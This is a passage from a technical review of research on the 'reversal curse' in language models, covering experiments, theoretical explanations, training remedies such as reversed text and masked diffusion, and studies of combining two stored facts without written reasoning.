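$$\log p(\text{correct name} \mid \text{description}) \quad\text{with}\quad \log p(\text{random name} \mid \text{description}).$$

They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no statistically significant difference in any of the 12 runs. With 30 facts per run, the test could have missed a small effect. But the averages show no sign of one, since the random name was slightly more probable than the correct one in 11 of the 12 runs.

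The models still failed to generalize to the reverse direction when the researchers varied the training settings, repeated the experiment with Llama-7B, or trained the smallest GPT-3 model on a dataset of 40,000 documents. The GPT-3 model correctly answered 99.9% of direct questions about facts stated with the description first, but none of the reverse questions.

Berglund and colleagues also tested whether Llama models could follow instructions they had read in training. Some models were trained on instructions that put the question first, such as "Answer 'What was your favorite book as a child?' with 'Charlotte's Web'", and others on instructions that put the answer first. The training text also included examples of 1,000 of the questions being answered as instructed, and the test used 100 others. Models trained with the question first gave the required answer more than 80% of the time,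 compared with less than 7% for models trained with the answer first. Berglund and colleagues attributed the second group's correct answers to chance.

### Finding a person from a biography

Facts learned in pretraining might behave differently from a few dozen facts added by fine-tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with their 100,000 invented biographies, which all begin with the person's name. They asked the model for a person's first or full name, given anything from the birth date alone to all six attributes, a task they call inverse search. As in their other experiments, they used half of the people in the example questions and the other half in the test.

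Accuracy was close to zero even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name. Mixing the questions into pretraining had greatly improved answers to direct questions but did not help here. Models more than five times as large, trained on biographies of up to 5 million people in a vast number of wordings, had almost identical results.

Accuracy improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li changed the biographies so that at least one attribute came before the first mention of the name. One version opens with "The person was born on October 2, 1996" and names Anya Briar Forger in the second sentence. Accuracy did not improve in another version, where the full name appears in every sentence and the sentences are shuffled, so Anya's birth date often comes just before a later mention of her name. The model could presumably copy the name from earlier in the biography without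 learning whose birth date it was.

Roger Grosse and colleagues estimated how much each pretraining text influenced a model's answers. According to Berglund and colleagues, Grosse's team found that, in models with up to 52 billion parameters, texts that named the two entities in the same order as the prompt and its answer had far more influence than texts that named them in the reverse order. The method relies on a series of approximations, but it does not depend on invented facts.

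### Celebrities and their parents

In the best-known example of the reversal curse, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name him when asked for her son. Berglund and colleagues asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named 79% of them, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. They then asked ten times per parent for the name of a child, and GPT-4 named the celebrity at least once for 33% of the pairs (a figure caption in the paper gives 28%). These scores are now mainly of historical interest because they come from the 2023 version of GPT-4.

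The two percentages also have different bases. The 79% is a share of all the parents, but the 33% covers only pairs in which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its child-to-parent score on those pairs is necessarily 100%. This selection exaggerates the asymmetry because it leaves out any pair for which GPT-4 could name the child but not the parent.

OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about individuals, so it may have withheld some names. Berglund and colleagues therefore tested Llama models that had no such training, and these were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

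A more serious problem is that people write far more about Tom Cruise than about his mother. Most texts that mention both are probably about him and name him first, so the order of the names could explain GPT-4's failure. But her name also appears much less often in GPT-4's training text, so the model might have trouble recalling anything about her in either direction. Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions from this experiment tentative because they did not know what that text contained. The experiments with invented people avoid this difference in frequency because each name appears exactly as often as its description.

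Some evidence from real text also separates the effect of order from that of frequency. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave GPT-4 sentences from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8%. Neighboring sentences appear together in every copy of the novel, so frequency can hardly explain the gap. However, a sentence in a novel does not imply the one before it, so this tests memory of a text rather than of a fact and its inverse. GPT-4 could often find the preceding verse in the Bible, but it did so by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with the new number. On the web, verse numbers appear both before and after the verses.

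*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports that including reversed text in pretraining made models significantly better at naming a celebrity when given the celebrity's parent, compared with ordinary training on a matched amount of data. Reversing a text does not change how often it mentions each person, so word order probably accounts for at least part of the gap between the two directions.

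### Facts in the prompt and multiple-choice questions

When Berglund and colleagues put the sentence about an invented person in the prompt, along with three worked examples, GPT-3 reversed it almost perfectly. Even the smallest version, with 350 million parameters, scored 100% in one direction and 97% in the other.

Multiple-choice questions fall between this and recall, because they supply both the name and the description without showing which name goes with which description. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six open chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on Berglund's name-first and description-first facts. They asked about each fact in both directions, with and without four answer options. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the six models. Scores without options measure how many of the correct answer's words appeared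 in the reply. Guessing among the four options would score 25%.

| Order in the training text | Question gives | Score without options | Score with four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | Name | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name, then description | Description | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description, then name | Name | 5–11% | 24–28% |
| Description, then name | Description | 85–94% | 22–31% |

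The second row resembles what Calderon and colleagues found on WikiProfile. The last row is stranger, because a model trained on the sentence "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne" could say who composed the piece but did no better than chance at choosing Hawthorne from a list of four. Two models with 70 billion parameters showed the same pattern, as did smaller models trained on invented book titles and plots. In the book experiment, the models could choose correctly from the options only when the title had come before the plot in training.

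Lin and colleagues attribute this to models starting recall from names. On this account, a model given a description and four names recalls what it knows about each name and looks for a match. This works only if the model learned to go from names to descriptions.

To test the explanation, the researchers asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. When the question gave a description and the names appeared only in the options, the models still began the fact with a name 82–97% of the time for name-first facts and 71–89% for description-first ones. In one case, LLaMA2-13B wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies", and then chose him over Hawthorne. The models without fine-tuning also began with the name at least 90% of the time in questions about 149 real celebrities. In the middle and later layers, names also had a larger measured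 effect on the answer than descriptions did.

These written facts only partly show what the models do when they answer immediately. On questions that gave a description, the name-first facts had an advantage of 38 to 48 points over the description-first facts when the models answered immediately, but only 5 to 14 points when they wrote a fact first. English sentences about people also often begin with a name, whatever the writer thought of first.

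The tendency was hard to train away. Training on the description-first facts for 20 passes instead of three left multiple-choice accuracy near chance. Adding multiple-choice questions about other invented people improved accuracy only for those people.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is more likely to be a failure of backward recall than a failure to understand that the two statements are equivalent, but their results fit a one-way association at least as well. If the models had stored a link in both directions and only failed to recall one of them, they should have recognized the right pairs regardless of the order in which they had read them, but they recognized pairs only when they had learned to go from name to description. Familiarity with words that often appear together cannot explain this, since names and descriptions appeared together equally often in both groups.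 This strengthens the earlier objection to Calderon and colleagues' inference that models have learned the association both ways.

### Newer models

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) repeated the one-way fine-tuning on three recent left-to-right models, using several sets of facts. One set, T-REx, contains facts that each link an entity to a description. These are some of the results for two of the models.

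| Training facts | Qwen-2.5-7B, direct | Qwen-2.5-7B, reverse | Qwen-3.5-4B, direct | Qwen-3.5-4B, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent to child | 89.9% | 0.5% | 99.0% | 3.0% |
| Child to parent | 89.0% | 1.4% | 100.0% | 1.0% |
| T-REx | 89.8% | 2.3% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The third model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, did somewhat better, scoring 15.9% when asked for the parent after training from parent to child. The pairs come from Berglund's experiment with real celebrities, so the model may already have learned some of the parents in pretraining. Qwen-3.5 can reason before it answers, but Jeon and colleagues limited answers to 32 tokens, too few for much reasoning, so their results concern recall without it.

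In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested whether models fail on reverse questions because they have seen too few facts in both directions. They trained a small model from scratch on 20,000 invented facts, 19,800 of which appeared in both directions, compared with 30 in Berglund's training set. With ordinary next-token training, the model's accuracy on reverse questions about the other 200 was still near 0%. Gemma-3 4B also scored near 0% after fine-tuning on Berglund's invented celebrities.

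On WikiProfile, by contrast, GPT-5 did only nine points worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, probably because its training text contained many of those facts in both orders. Berglund and colleagues had suggested that such repetition might hide the reversal curse for well-known facts, but that the curse would remain for people and things that few texts mention.

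## Causes of the reversal curse and training methods against it

Next-token training on "A is B" teaches a model to predict B after A, but not A after B. This explains why the model cannot reverse that fact, but not why models fail to learn a general rule for reversing facts from the thousands of others that their training text states in both orders. Researchers have attributed this failure to the order in which models predict tokens, the way training changes individual weights, and the way models represent names. Several training methods now enable models to answer reverse questions correctly, and their results help narrow down the cause.

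### Associations that grow in one direction

Consider a model that is nothing more than a table of scores. It covers two architects, Tolvik and Ferrer, and one building by each, a lighthouse and a bridge. Each of the four is a single token. Given a prompt that names $x$, the model turns the scores in row $x$ into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{W_{x,y}}}{\sum_v e^{W_{x,v}}}.$$

All scores start at zero, so every token has a probability of 25%. When the model trains on "Tolvik designed the lighthouse", gradient descent changes Tolvik's row by

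$$\Delta W_{\text{Tolvik},y} = \eta\,\bigl(t_y - p(y \mid \text{Tolvik})\bigr),$$

where $t_y$ is 1 for the lighthouse and 0 for the other tokens, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 1$, one step on this fact and one on "Ferrer designed the bridge" give these scores.

| Named in the prompt | Tolvik | Ferrer | Lighthouse | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolvik | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
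| Ferrer | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Lighthouse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probability of "lighthouse" after "Tolvik" is now 48%, and more training would bring it close to 100%. But the lighthouse row has not changed, so the probability of "Tolvik" after "lighthouse" is still 25%, and more training would not change it. Adding "The bridge is the work of Ferrer" to the training text would not raise it either, because that sentence changes only the bridge row.

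Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved that a one-layer transformer behaves much like this table. The proof assumes three-token sentences with one token per entity. With a vocabulary of $M$ tokens, the probability of the trained answer approaches 1, but the probability of the reverse answer never exceeds $1/M$, the level of a random guess. This holds even when the training text gives other pairs in both directions. Zhu and colleagues call the cause weight asymmetry. They also trained a 24-layer model on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 pairs in only one. For the 60 pairs, the probability of the reverse answer stayed the same or fell, and scores in that direction remained close to zero.

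A training rule that strengthened both directions of an association at once would remove the asymmetry, but it could also lead a model that has read "John is tall" to write "tall is John".

### The identity bridge

A real network computes the scores from shared weights instead of storing them in separate cells, so training on one fact can change the scores for another. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this effect in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* to teach the reverse direction without stating any fact in reverse.

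Their proofs concern a transformer with one attention layer. They assume that each entity's vector has nothing in common with any other's, that the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the one for "husband", and that attention always gives the entity and the relation equal weight. Training adjusts only two matrices, whose product serves as the table above. Gradient descent then tends towards the product with the smallest nuclear norm that still gets every training fact right by a fixed margin. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and minimizing it tends to produce matrices built from a few simple patterns.

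The first theorem covers models trained only on forward facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob". If there are at least two couples and the minimization has a single solution, the model gives every wife the same score when asked who Bob's wife is. The reverse block, which is exactly zero in the table, can be nonzero under the theorem, but it does not favor the right answer.

The proposed remedy, the identity bridge, is to add sentences that link each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". A simplified calculation shows why such empty statements could matter. Leave out the relations and the other couples, let the rows stand for Alice and Bob in the prompt and the columns for Alice and Bob as answers, and write $x$ for the missing link from Bob to Alice. The nuclear norms without and with the added sentences are

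$$\left\lVert\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\x&0\end{pmatrix}\right\rVert_* = 1+|x|, \qquad \left\lVert\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\x&1\end{pmatrix}\right\rVert_* = \sqrt{4+(1-x)^2}\quad(x\le 1).$$

The first is smallest at $x=0$ and the second at $x=1$. Once each name is linked to itself, the simplest matrix that fits the data also links Bob to Alice. Under similar assumptions, the second theorem proves that the right answer to the reverse question then gets the highest score.

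Ma and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on 100 random pairs of names. Accuracy on reverse questions stayed around zero with forward facts alone and rose to about 50% with the identity bridge. But the sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work on this model, so they had to replace it with "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". The best result also required repeating each forward fact six times. The model often learned a shortcut instead, repeating whatever name followed "wife of", so it answered that Bob's wife was Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were one-token numbers, but only 10% for three-token names. It also varied from 12% to 55% with the strength of weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small.

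The replacement sentence contains more information than the original. If the model treats "Alice's husband" as a reference to Bob, it is trained on the reverse question without seeing his name. It learns to answer "Alice" to a question about a wife, although no training sentence puts "Bob" before "Alice".

### The order of prediction

Kitouni and colleagues attribute the reversal curse to the training objective. The tokens of a text of length $D$ can be predicted in $D!$ orders, and next-token training uses only one. If they are right, a model that learns to predict any part of a text from any other part should not have the curse. They tested this with uniform-rate masking, which hides a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, and trains the model to restore them. Their data were arbitrary key-value pairs and biographies of 10,000 invented people.

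| Training method | Key to value | Value to key | Name to birth date | Birth date to name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Next token, on each text and its token-by-token reverse | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Uniform-rate masking | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68% |

Reversing the tokens fails because it also reverses the order of the tokens within names. Training a model to write "vik", "Tol", "Maren" after the lighthouse doesn't train it to write "Maren Tolvik". Masking a fixed share of tokens, as in BERT, gave only about 20% accuracy in either direction on the key-value task, which is consistent with the difficulty a BERT-style model had with the biographies described earlier.

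The benefit was smaller on real text. On facts from Wikipedia passages, small models trained from scratch with uniform-rate masking answered 7.9% of reverse questions and 11% of direct questions correctly, while those trained on next-token prediction answered 4.3% and 14%. The masking objective is harder to learn because it involves predicting distant words from a few fragments. On the biographies, accuracy on reverse questions kept improving long after accuracy on direct questions had reached 100%.

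These comparisons used different architectures for different objectives, although the researchers report consistent results with a single architecture. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, changed only the objective. They fine-tuned GLM, which can be trained either to predict the next token or to restore a hidden stretch of text from the words on both sides, known as blank infilling. The training data were Berglund's facts about invented people, with the name before the description. When asked for a name given the description, both sizes of GLM scored 0% after next-token training, but they scored 88% and 74% after blank infilling.

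Lv and colleagues then adapted Llama to a similar objective by using attention in both directions during fine-tuning. Its scores rose from 0% to 68% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 72% for the 13-billion one. But neither blank infilling nor the adapted method solved the problem when the training text put the description before the name and the model was asked for the description. The adapted method made the correct description more probable, but the model still didn't produce it. Lv and colleagues suggest that models have learned to assign probability to many possible descriptions of one person, which makes it hard to produce a particular one.

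### One entity in two roles

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found that models can learn to reverse facts with ordinary left-to-right prediction. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch, representing each entity by a single learned vector instead of a name. The training data included facts about one set of entities in both directions and about another set in only one. On the missing reverse facts, the models scored a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98, each at its best point in training. This measure is 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. When Wang and Sun gave the entities two-token names, like a first name and surname, accuracy fell to 0.0% regardless of the number of layers.

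One of two proposed reasons for the reversal curse is that a model represents an entity in its lower layers when reading about it, but in its upper layers when about to name it. If training does not link the two representations, the network has no connection between the Tolvik it read about as the lighthouse's designer and the Tolvik it could give as an answer.

Second, learning about one entity can disturb what the network represents about another. Suppose one layer produces representations $a$ and $b$ of two entities from activations $u$ and $v$. Ignoring changes in the activations themselves, a training step changes $a$ by

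$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\lVert u\rVert^2 g_a - \eta\,(u\cdot v)\,g_b,$$

where $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the gradients of the loss with respect to the two representations. The first term is the change that the loss calls for. The second comes from the other entity, and it grows as the two sets of activations overlap, which is likely when names share tokens.

Wang and Sun tested the first idea by training a model to predict the next entity's internal representation instead of its tokens. The model could reverse many facts, but it did worse when it had more layers or when more entities shared each token in their names. Some deeper models scored near zero once 20 entities shared each token. Adding a memory layer, which gives each name something close to its own slot, greatly improved the results. Widening an ordinary network to about the same number of effective parameters helped only a little, so extra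 capacity does not explain the gain. The memory layer did not help at all when the model still predicted tokens.

These designs are far from a general solution because the researchers had to specify where in the network each entity would be represented. The memory layer also relied on every name belonging to exactly one entity, so nicknames and shared names would cause problems.

### Testing the explanations against each other

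The three accounts are largely compatible. The weight asymmetry account describes what gradient descent does when the objective trains only one direction, and the binding account explains why the network does not make up for this by learning a general rule.

Experiments that change one factor at a time show that the training objective and the representation of names each explain only part of the reversal curse. Lv and colleagues kept the model and the facts the same and changed only the objective, which raised the score from 0% to as much as 88%. Wang and Sun kept left-to-right prediction and changed how entities entered the model, which also turned complete failure into success. One-way prediction therefore removes the direct training signal for the reverse fact, but does not by itself make reversal impossible.

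The one real conflict is between the results of Zhu and colleagues and those of Wang and Sun. Zhu and colleagues' 24-layer model also had one token per entity, but it still failed to reverse facts. It learned from 140 two-way pairs and one pair of inverse relations, whereas Wang and Sun used at least 2,500 entities in their two-way facts, six pairs of relations and 3 million training steps. Repeating Zhu and colleagues' experiment at Wang and Sun's scale would show whether enough examples can remove the asymmetry.

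The accounts also lead to different predictions about names. If poor binding is part of the cause, facts about entities with short, distinctive names should be easier to reverse, even with the same objective and order of facts. Ma and colleagues' results with one-token and three-token names fit this prediction. A fixed order of prediction gives no particular reason to expect such a steep drop for longer names, although they do give the model more chances to make a mistake.

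### Training on reversed text

Apart from letting a model think before it answers, the most direct remedy is to train it on text in reverse order too. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* trains a model on every text twice, once as written and once reversed, still predicting from left to right. For example, "Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" could become "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was Cruise". The name stays whole, so the model practices producing "Cruise" after his mother's complete name. Another version cuts the text into segments of random length and reverses the order of the segments, so there is no need to identify names.

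The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Berglund's invented people and asked reverse questions.

| Fine-tuning text | Name-first facts, asked for the name | Description-first facts, asked for the description |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Original and reversed, names kept whole | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Original and reversed in random segments of up to 25 tokens | 99.0% | 70.0% |

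The second method fails on descriptions because the model needs to have seen the whole answer in its normal word order, and this method preserves word order only within names. In a symbolic task with five-word names, random segments of at most two words gave 22.7% accuracy, segments of up to three gave 79.2%, and segments of up to five gave 100%.

A model trained on reversed text can also link facts to the wrong cue. When the researchers reversed Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies but kept names whole, the model recalled 99.0% of names from all six attributes together but 0.0% from the birth date alone. The name comes after all the attributes in a reversed biography, so the model can link it to the combination without linking it to any one of them.

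In pretraining, the gains were small. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens in both directions named the celebrity child of a given parent at least once in ten attempts for 10.4% of questions, compared with 3.9% for a model trained with the same amount of computing on two trillion tokens of ordinary text. The reverse-trained model averaged 47.6% on standard benchmarks, and the two-trillion-token model averaged 49.4%. A model trained on the same trillion tokens in the ordinary direction only averaged 47.5%, so the method lowers benchmark scores when computing power is the limit but not when the supply of text is.

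Reversed text can also teach false facts. "Alice likes Bob" does not imply "Bob likes Alice", and a model that reads both orders without any sign of which is reversed may treat them alike. Kitouni and colleagues tested this with chains of three entities, in which A leads to B and B leads to C. The model drew the wrong inference in 44% of cases when names were kept whole but reversed sequences were left unmarked. Adding markers around the reversed sequences reduced this to 0%.

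### Masked diffusion models

A masked diffusion model generates text by starting from blanks and filling them in over several steps, in any order. It is trained to restore tokens hidden at random, much as in uniform-rate masking. The reversal curse affects these models less, and the usual explanation is that they learn to predict each part of a sentence from the text on both sides of it.

Training on "___ designed the lighthouse" teaches the model to restore "Tolvik" when the lighthouse comes after the blank. In the question "The lighthouse is the work of ___", the lighthouse comes before the blank. Jeon and colleagues argue that to answer it, the model needs some way to apply what it learned from the first order to the second.

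Their answer is that the network stores the link separately from the position. In a one-layer model, and in the notation of the table above, a visible token $B$ at position $j$ adds

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,W_{B,A}$$

to the score of answer $A$ at the blank in position $i$. The attention weight $\alpha_{i,j}$ depends on where the two tokens stand, but $W_{B,A}$ does not. Training on the first arrangement raises $W_{B,A}$, so the second can use it too, provided the blank still pays enough attention to $B$. Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores in the two arrangements are positively correlated on average under RoPE, a common way of encoding position. The proof rests on a statistical assumption about the network's vectors that they do not claim holds in practical models.

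In one experiment, one-layer models were trained on pairs of letters that always appeared in one order. Across four sequence lengths, the diffusion model got between 34% and 56% of the reversed pairs right, while a next-token model got 0%. Changing only the position encoding had a large effect. For sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 11.5% with an encoding that mixes position into each token's stored content, 43.1% with RoPE, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adjusts attention according to distance. The training objective was the same each time, so random masking cannot fully explain the reverse accuracy.

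Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaDA, a large diffusion model, on parent-child facts in one order. The probability of the right answer to reverse questions rose throughout training but stayed lower than for direct questions. The letter pairs involved no relation, so reversing them was always correct. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain how a model learns which relations can be reversed, or when it would reverse ones that can't.

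### Whether the two directions become one fact

A model that answers both the direct and the reverse question might store one fact that it can use in both directions, or two separate associations. Coda-Forno and colleagues investigated this with two kinds of masked training. The first was ordinary masking with attention in both directions. The second kept left-to-right attention but showed the model each sentence with words missing, then had it predict the full sentence. On Berglund's dataset of invented people, BERT-Large trained with the first method answered 86.4% of reverse questions correctly, and Gemma-3 4B trained with the second answered 45.0%.

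They then repeated the training without ever hiding the source entity, the one named first in the training sentence. Accuracy on reverse questions fell to 0% for both methods on all three datasets where they could run the test. Attention in both directions is therefore not enough to answer reverse questions. The model has to be trained to produce the source entity, and reversed text and the identity bridge also train it to do this.

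Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for a shared representation by comparing the model's internal activations just before it answered a direct question and the matching reverse one. The two were far apart on average, but distance alone is weak evidence, since the questions contain different words and require different answers. They also trained a linear probe on the differences between activations to distinguish a fact and its reverse from other pairs of facts. With the left-to-right method, the probe could not distinguish reversed pairs from pairs of unrelated facts. With ordinary masking, it mostly confused reversed pairs with pairs of facts about the same source. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, though they do not rule out a nonlinear link.

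This is consistent with Jeon and colleagues' theory, in which the two arrangements share stored evidence only for the link from the lighthouse to Tolvik, whichever comes first in the sentence. The link from Tolvik to the lighthouse is stored in a different cell of the table. Masked training fills both cells because it hides each name in turn. If the source is never hidden, one of the cells stays empty.

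Changing a fact in one direction and checking it in the other is a more direct test. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, edited facts in two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, by adjusting weights in their early MLPs. They taught the models a new object for a given subject, which worked on about 95% of the original prompts, and then asked the models the reverse question.

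| Edit | LLaDA-8B, reverse questions | Dream-7B, reverse questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Forward and reverse | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Forward and reverse, each fitted to many masked versions of the statement | 63.2% | 83.6% |

The forward edit did not change recall in the reverse direction. Guo and colleagues found that the early layers look up a fact using a combination of the visible entity and the wording of the relation, so a reverse question starts the lookup from a different combination. In LLaDA, reverse questions activated a forward edit at 8% of its full strength, but at 56% after the researchers added a reverse edit.

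This kind of edit is much narrower than ordinary diffusion training, which would have hidden the subject as well as the object. It shows that attention in both directions does not automatically carry a change over to the reverse fact. Someone correcting a fact in such a model would have to correct it in each direction, and could easily miss the second correction because forward-only edits raised scores on judgement questions about the reverse fact by 8 points in LLaDA and 14 in Dream, without improving recall of the answer.

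## Evidence on combining two stored facts without written reasoning

To answer "On which island is the lighthouse that Maren Tolvik designed?", a model must combine two facts: which lighthouse Tolvik designed and which island it is on. The question uses both facts in the direction the training text states them, so the reversal curse does not apply. Models that know both facts still often get such questions wrong when they have to answer immediately. The newest models do better, but their accuracy still falls steeply as the chain of facts gets longer.

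### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced a measure of this failure, the compositionality gap. A researcher asks a model about each fact separately and then asks the two-hop question. Among the questions for which the model knows both facts, the gap is the share of two-hop questions it gets wrong:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{N(\text{both facts correct, two-hop answer wrong})}{N(\text{both facts correct})}.$$

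Questions with an unknown fact don't count, so the measure excludes plain ignorance.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses 20 chains of facts written for the study, one of which leads from Hamlet to Denmark to Copenhagen. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered all 20 questions about the first fact and all 20 about the second, but only 12 of the 20 two-hop questions, a gap of 40%. With a second wording of the two-hop questions, it got 14 right, a gap of 30%. Gemma-3-1B also answered every single-fact question correctly, but got only 11 two-hop questions right with either wording, a gap of 45%. The models typically went wrong by stopping halfway, for example by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

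The gap depends heavily on which facts a test combines. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) reports that one model's gap ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks. Across four tasks combined, the gap was no smaller for Llama 3 405B than for Llama 3 70B. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a model of the same generation that could reason for up to 2,000 tokens before answering.

### Answers that need no combining

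A correct answer to a two-hop question does not prove that the model combined two facts. Another of the 20 chains leads from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. A model asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands could answer "Paris" because the tower is there, without retrieving France. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model might guess the correct answer, the United States, because she is American. The model may also have read the answer in training. Many texts about the song "Imagine" mention Yoko Ono, so a model could name her as the spouse of its performer without going through John Lennon.

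Correct answers that come from memorization or guessing make the gap look smaller than it is. Researchers can filter these out by dropping questions whose first entity and answer appear together in training text, and questions that the model still gets right when part of the question is missing. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) cite work by Sohee Yang and colleagues showing that memorized answers explain most, but not all, of the success on two-hop questions about real facts. Balesni and colleagues caution, however, that researchers can't settle how much memorization contributes because an entire pretraining corpus is too difficult to filter.

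A database of facts can substitute for the training text. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains from Wikidata and removed any in which two non-neighboring entities were directly linked in the database. They also removed chains in which one entity's name contained the name of a later one. These filters should catch cases like the Eiffel Tower, but they can't catch every pair of entities that appears together somewhere on the web.

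### Invented spouses and birth cities

Balesni and colleagues used invented facts. They generated 693 chains in which one person is married to another, who was born in a city. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. Because the facts were invented, no model could have read where Russ's spouse was born, and nothing about Russ indicates the city.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on questions and answers about these people, with each question worded 30 ways. They divided the chains into two groups.

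| Chains | Single-fact questions | Two-hop questions, with and without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | In training | In training |
| 243 | In training | Only in the test |

The first group gave the models many examples of combining a marriage with a birthplace. The test measured whether the models could do the same for the second group, whose facts they had learned only one at a time.

All four models learned the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the new two-hop questions when they wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. Throughout training, the two open models assigned almost the same probability to the correct cities as to the same cities shuffled among the questions. Berglund and colleagues had earlier tested reverse questions and also found no sign that models favored the right name.

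They then tried two ways of helping Llama. The first was to control which layers stored each fact. A network can use the spouse to look up the birthplace only if it finds the spouse in an earlier layer, so they trained the marriages into layers 0–12 and the birthplaces into layers 12–24. They then trained all the layers on the two-hop questions, and ran the whole sequence twice. The correct answers became slightly more probable but stayed close to chance. If storage order were the only obstacle, the model should have reached about 50% accuracy without any help, because facts stored at random depths should be in the right order about half the time.

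The second intervention added a term to the training objective that rewarded the model for representing the spouse internally. This term pushed the layer-10 hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "Russ's spouse" to resemble or predict "Hay". The model learned to do this for the chains whose two-hop questions were in training but not for the others, and its accuracy on the others' two-hop questions did not improve.

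### When models can combine facts

Balesni and colleagues also found three settings in which immediate answers were better than chance. In the first, Llama learned both facts of a chain from the same training document, with the marriage before the birthplace. This is weak evidence of combining, because a document that mentions Russ and then Showing also trains the model to predict Showing directly from Russ. The researchers suggest this explanation themselves. In the second setting, the prompt of a model without fine-tuning contained both facts, along with those of ten other chains. The model had to combine the facts but not retrieve them from its weights.

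The third setting gives the clearest evidence that a model can combine stored facts. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on invented facts linking invented people to real things, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". They then asked two-hop questions that also required a real fact from pretraining, such as who created Nadia's favorite programming language. They repeated this with 17 sets of about 20 facts each. Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. No text could have linked Nadia Hassan-Virtanen to Scala's creator, so the model must have combined the two facts. But even if all its correct answers came from cases where it knew the real fact, it combined the two in only about three in ten of those cases.

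For comparison, *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) reports that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters correctly answered 51–55% of two-hop questions based entirely on facts from pretraining. Models may be able to answer those questions using shortcuts that don't work for questions about the invented people, so the difference in accuracy doesn't show how much harder it is to use a fine-tuned fact.

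Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can combine two separately learned facts as long as one of them comes from pretraining. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because the pretrained fact was always the second in the chain, and the order may matter. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on symbolic facts and on two-hop questions about some of them. The models learned to combine new pairs of facts if the second fact had been the second step of a training question, even if the first had never appeared in one. They always failed if the second fact had appeared only on its own.

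This could explain the whole pattern. Pretraining text may often have required a model to use what it knows about Scala after reading an indirect description of the language, but nothing in training had required Llama to use Hay's birthplace after reading "Russ's spouse". If this explanation is right, models should fail to combine a real first fact with an invented second one. Balesni and colleagues did not test that combination.

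Models can fail to combine two facts even when they learned both in pretraining. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models learned about invented people from the kind of varied biographies that had made single facts easy to extract in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. They answered single-fact questions almost perfectly but did no better than chance on two-hop and three-hop questions. Adding two-hop questions about some of the people to the fine-tuning did not help with questions about the others, and larger models failed in the same way.

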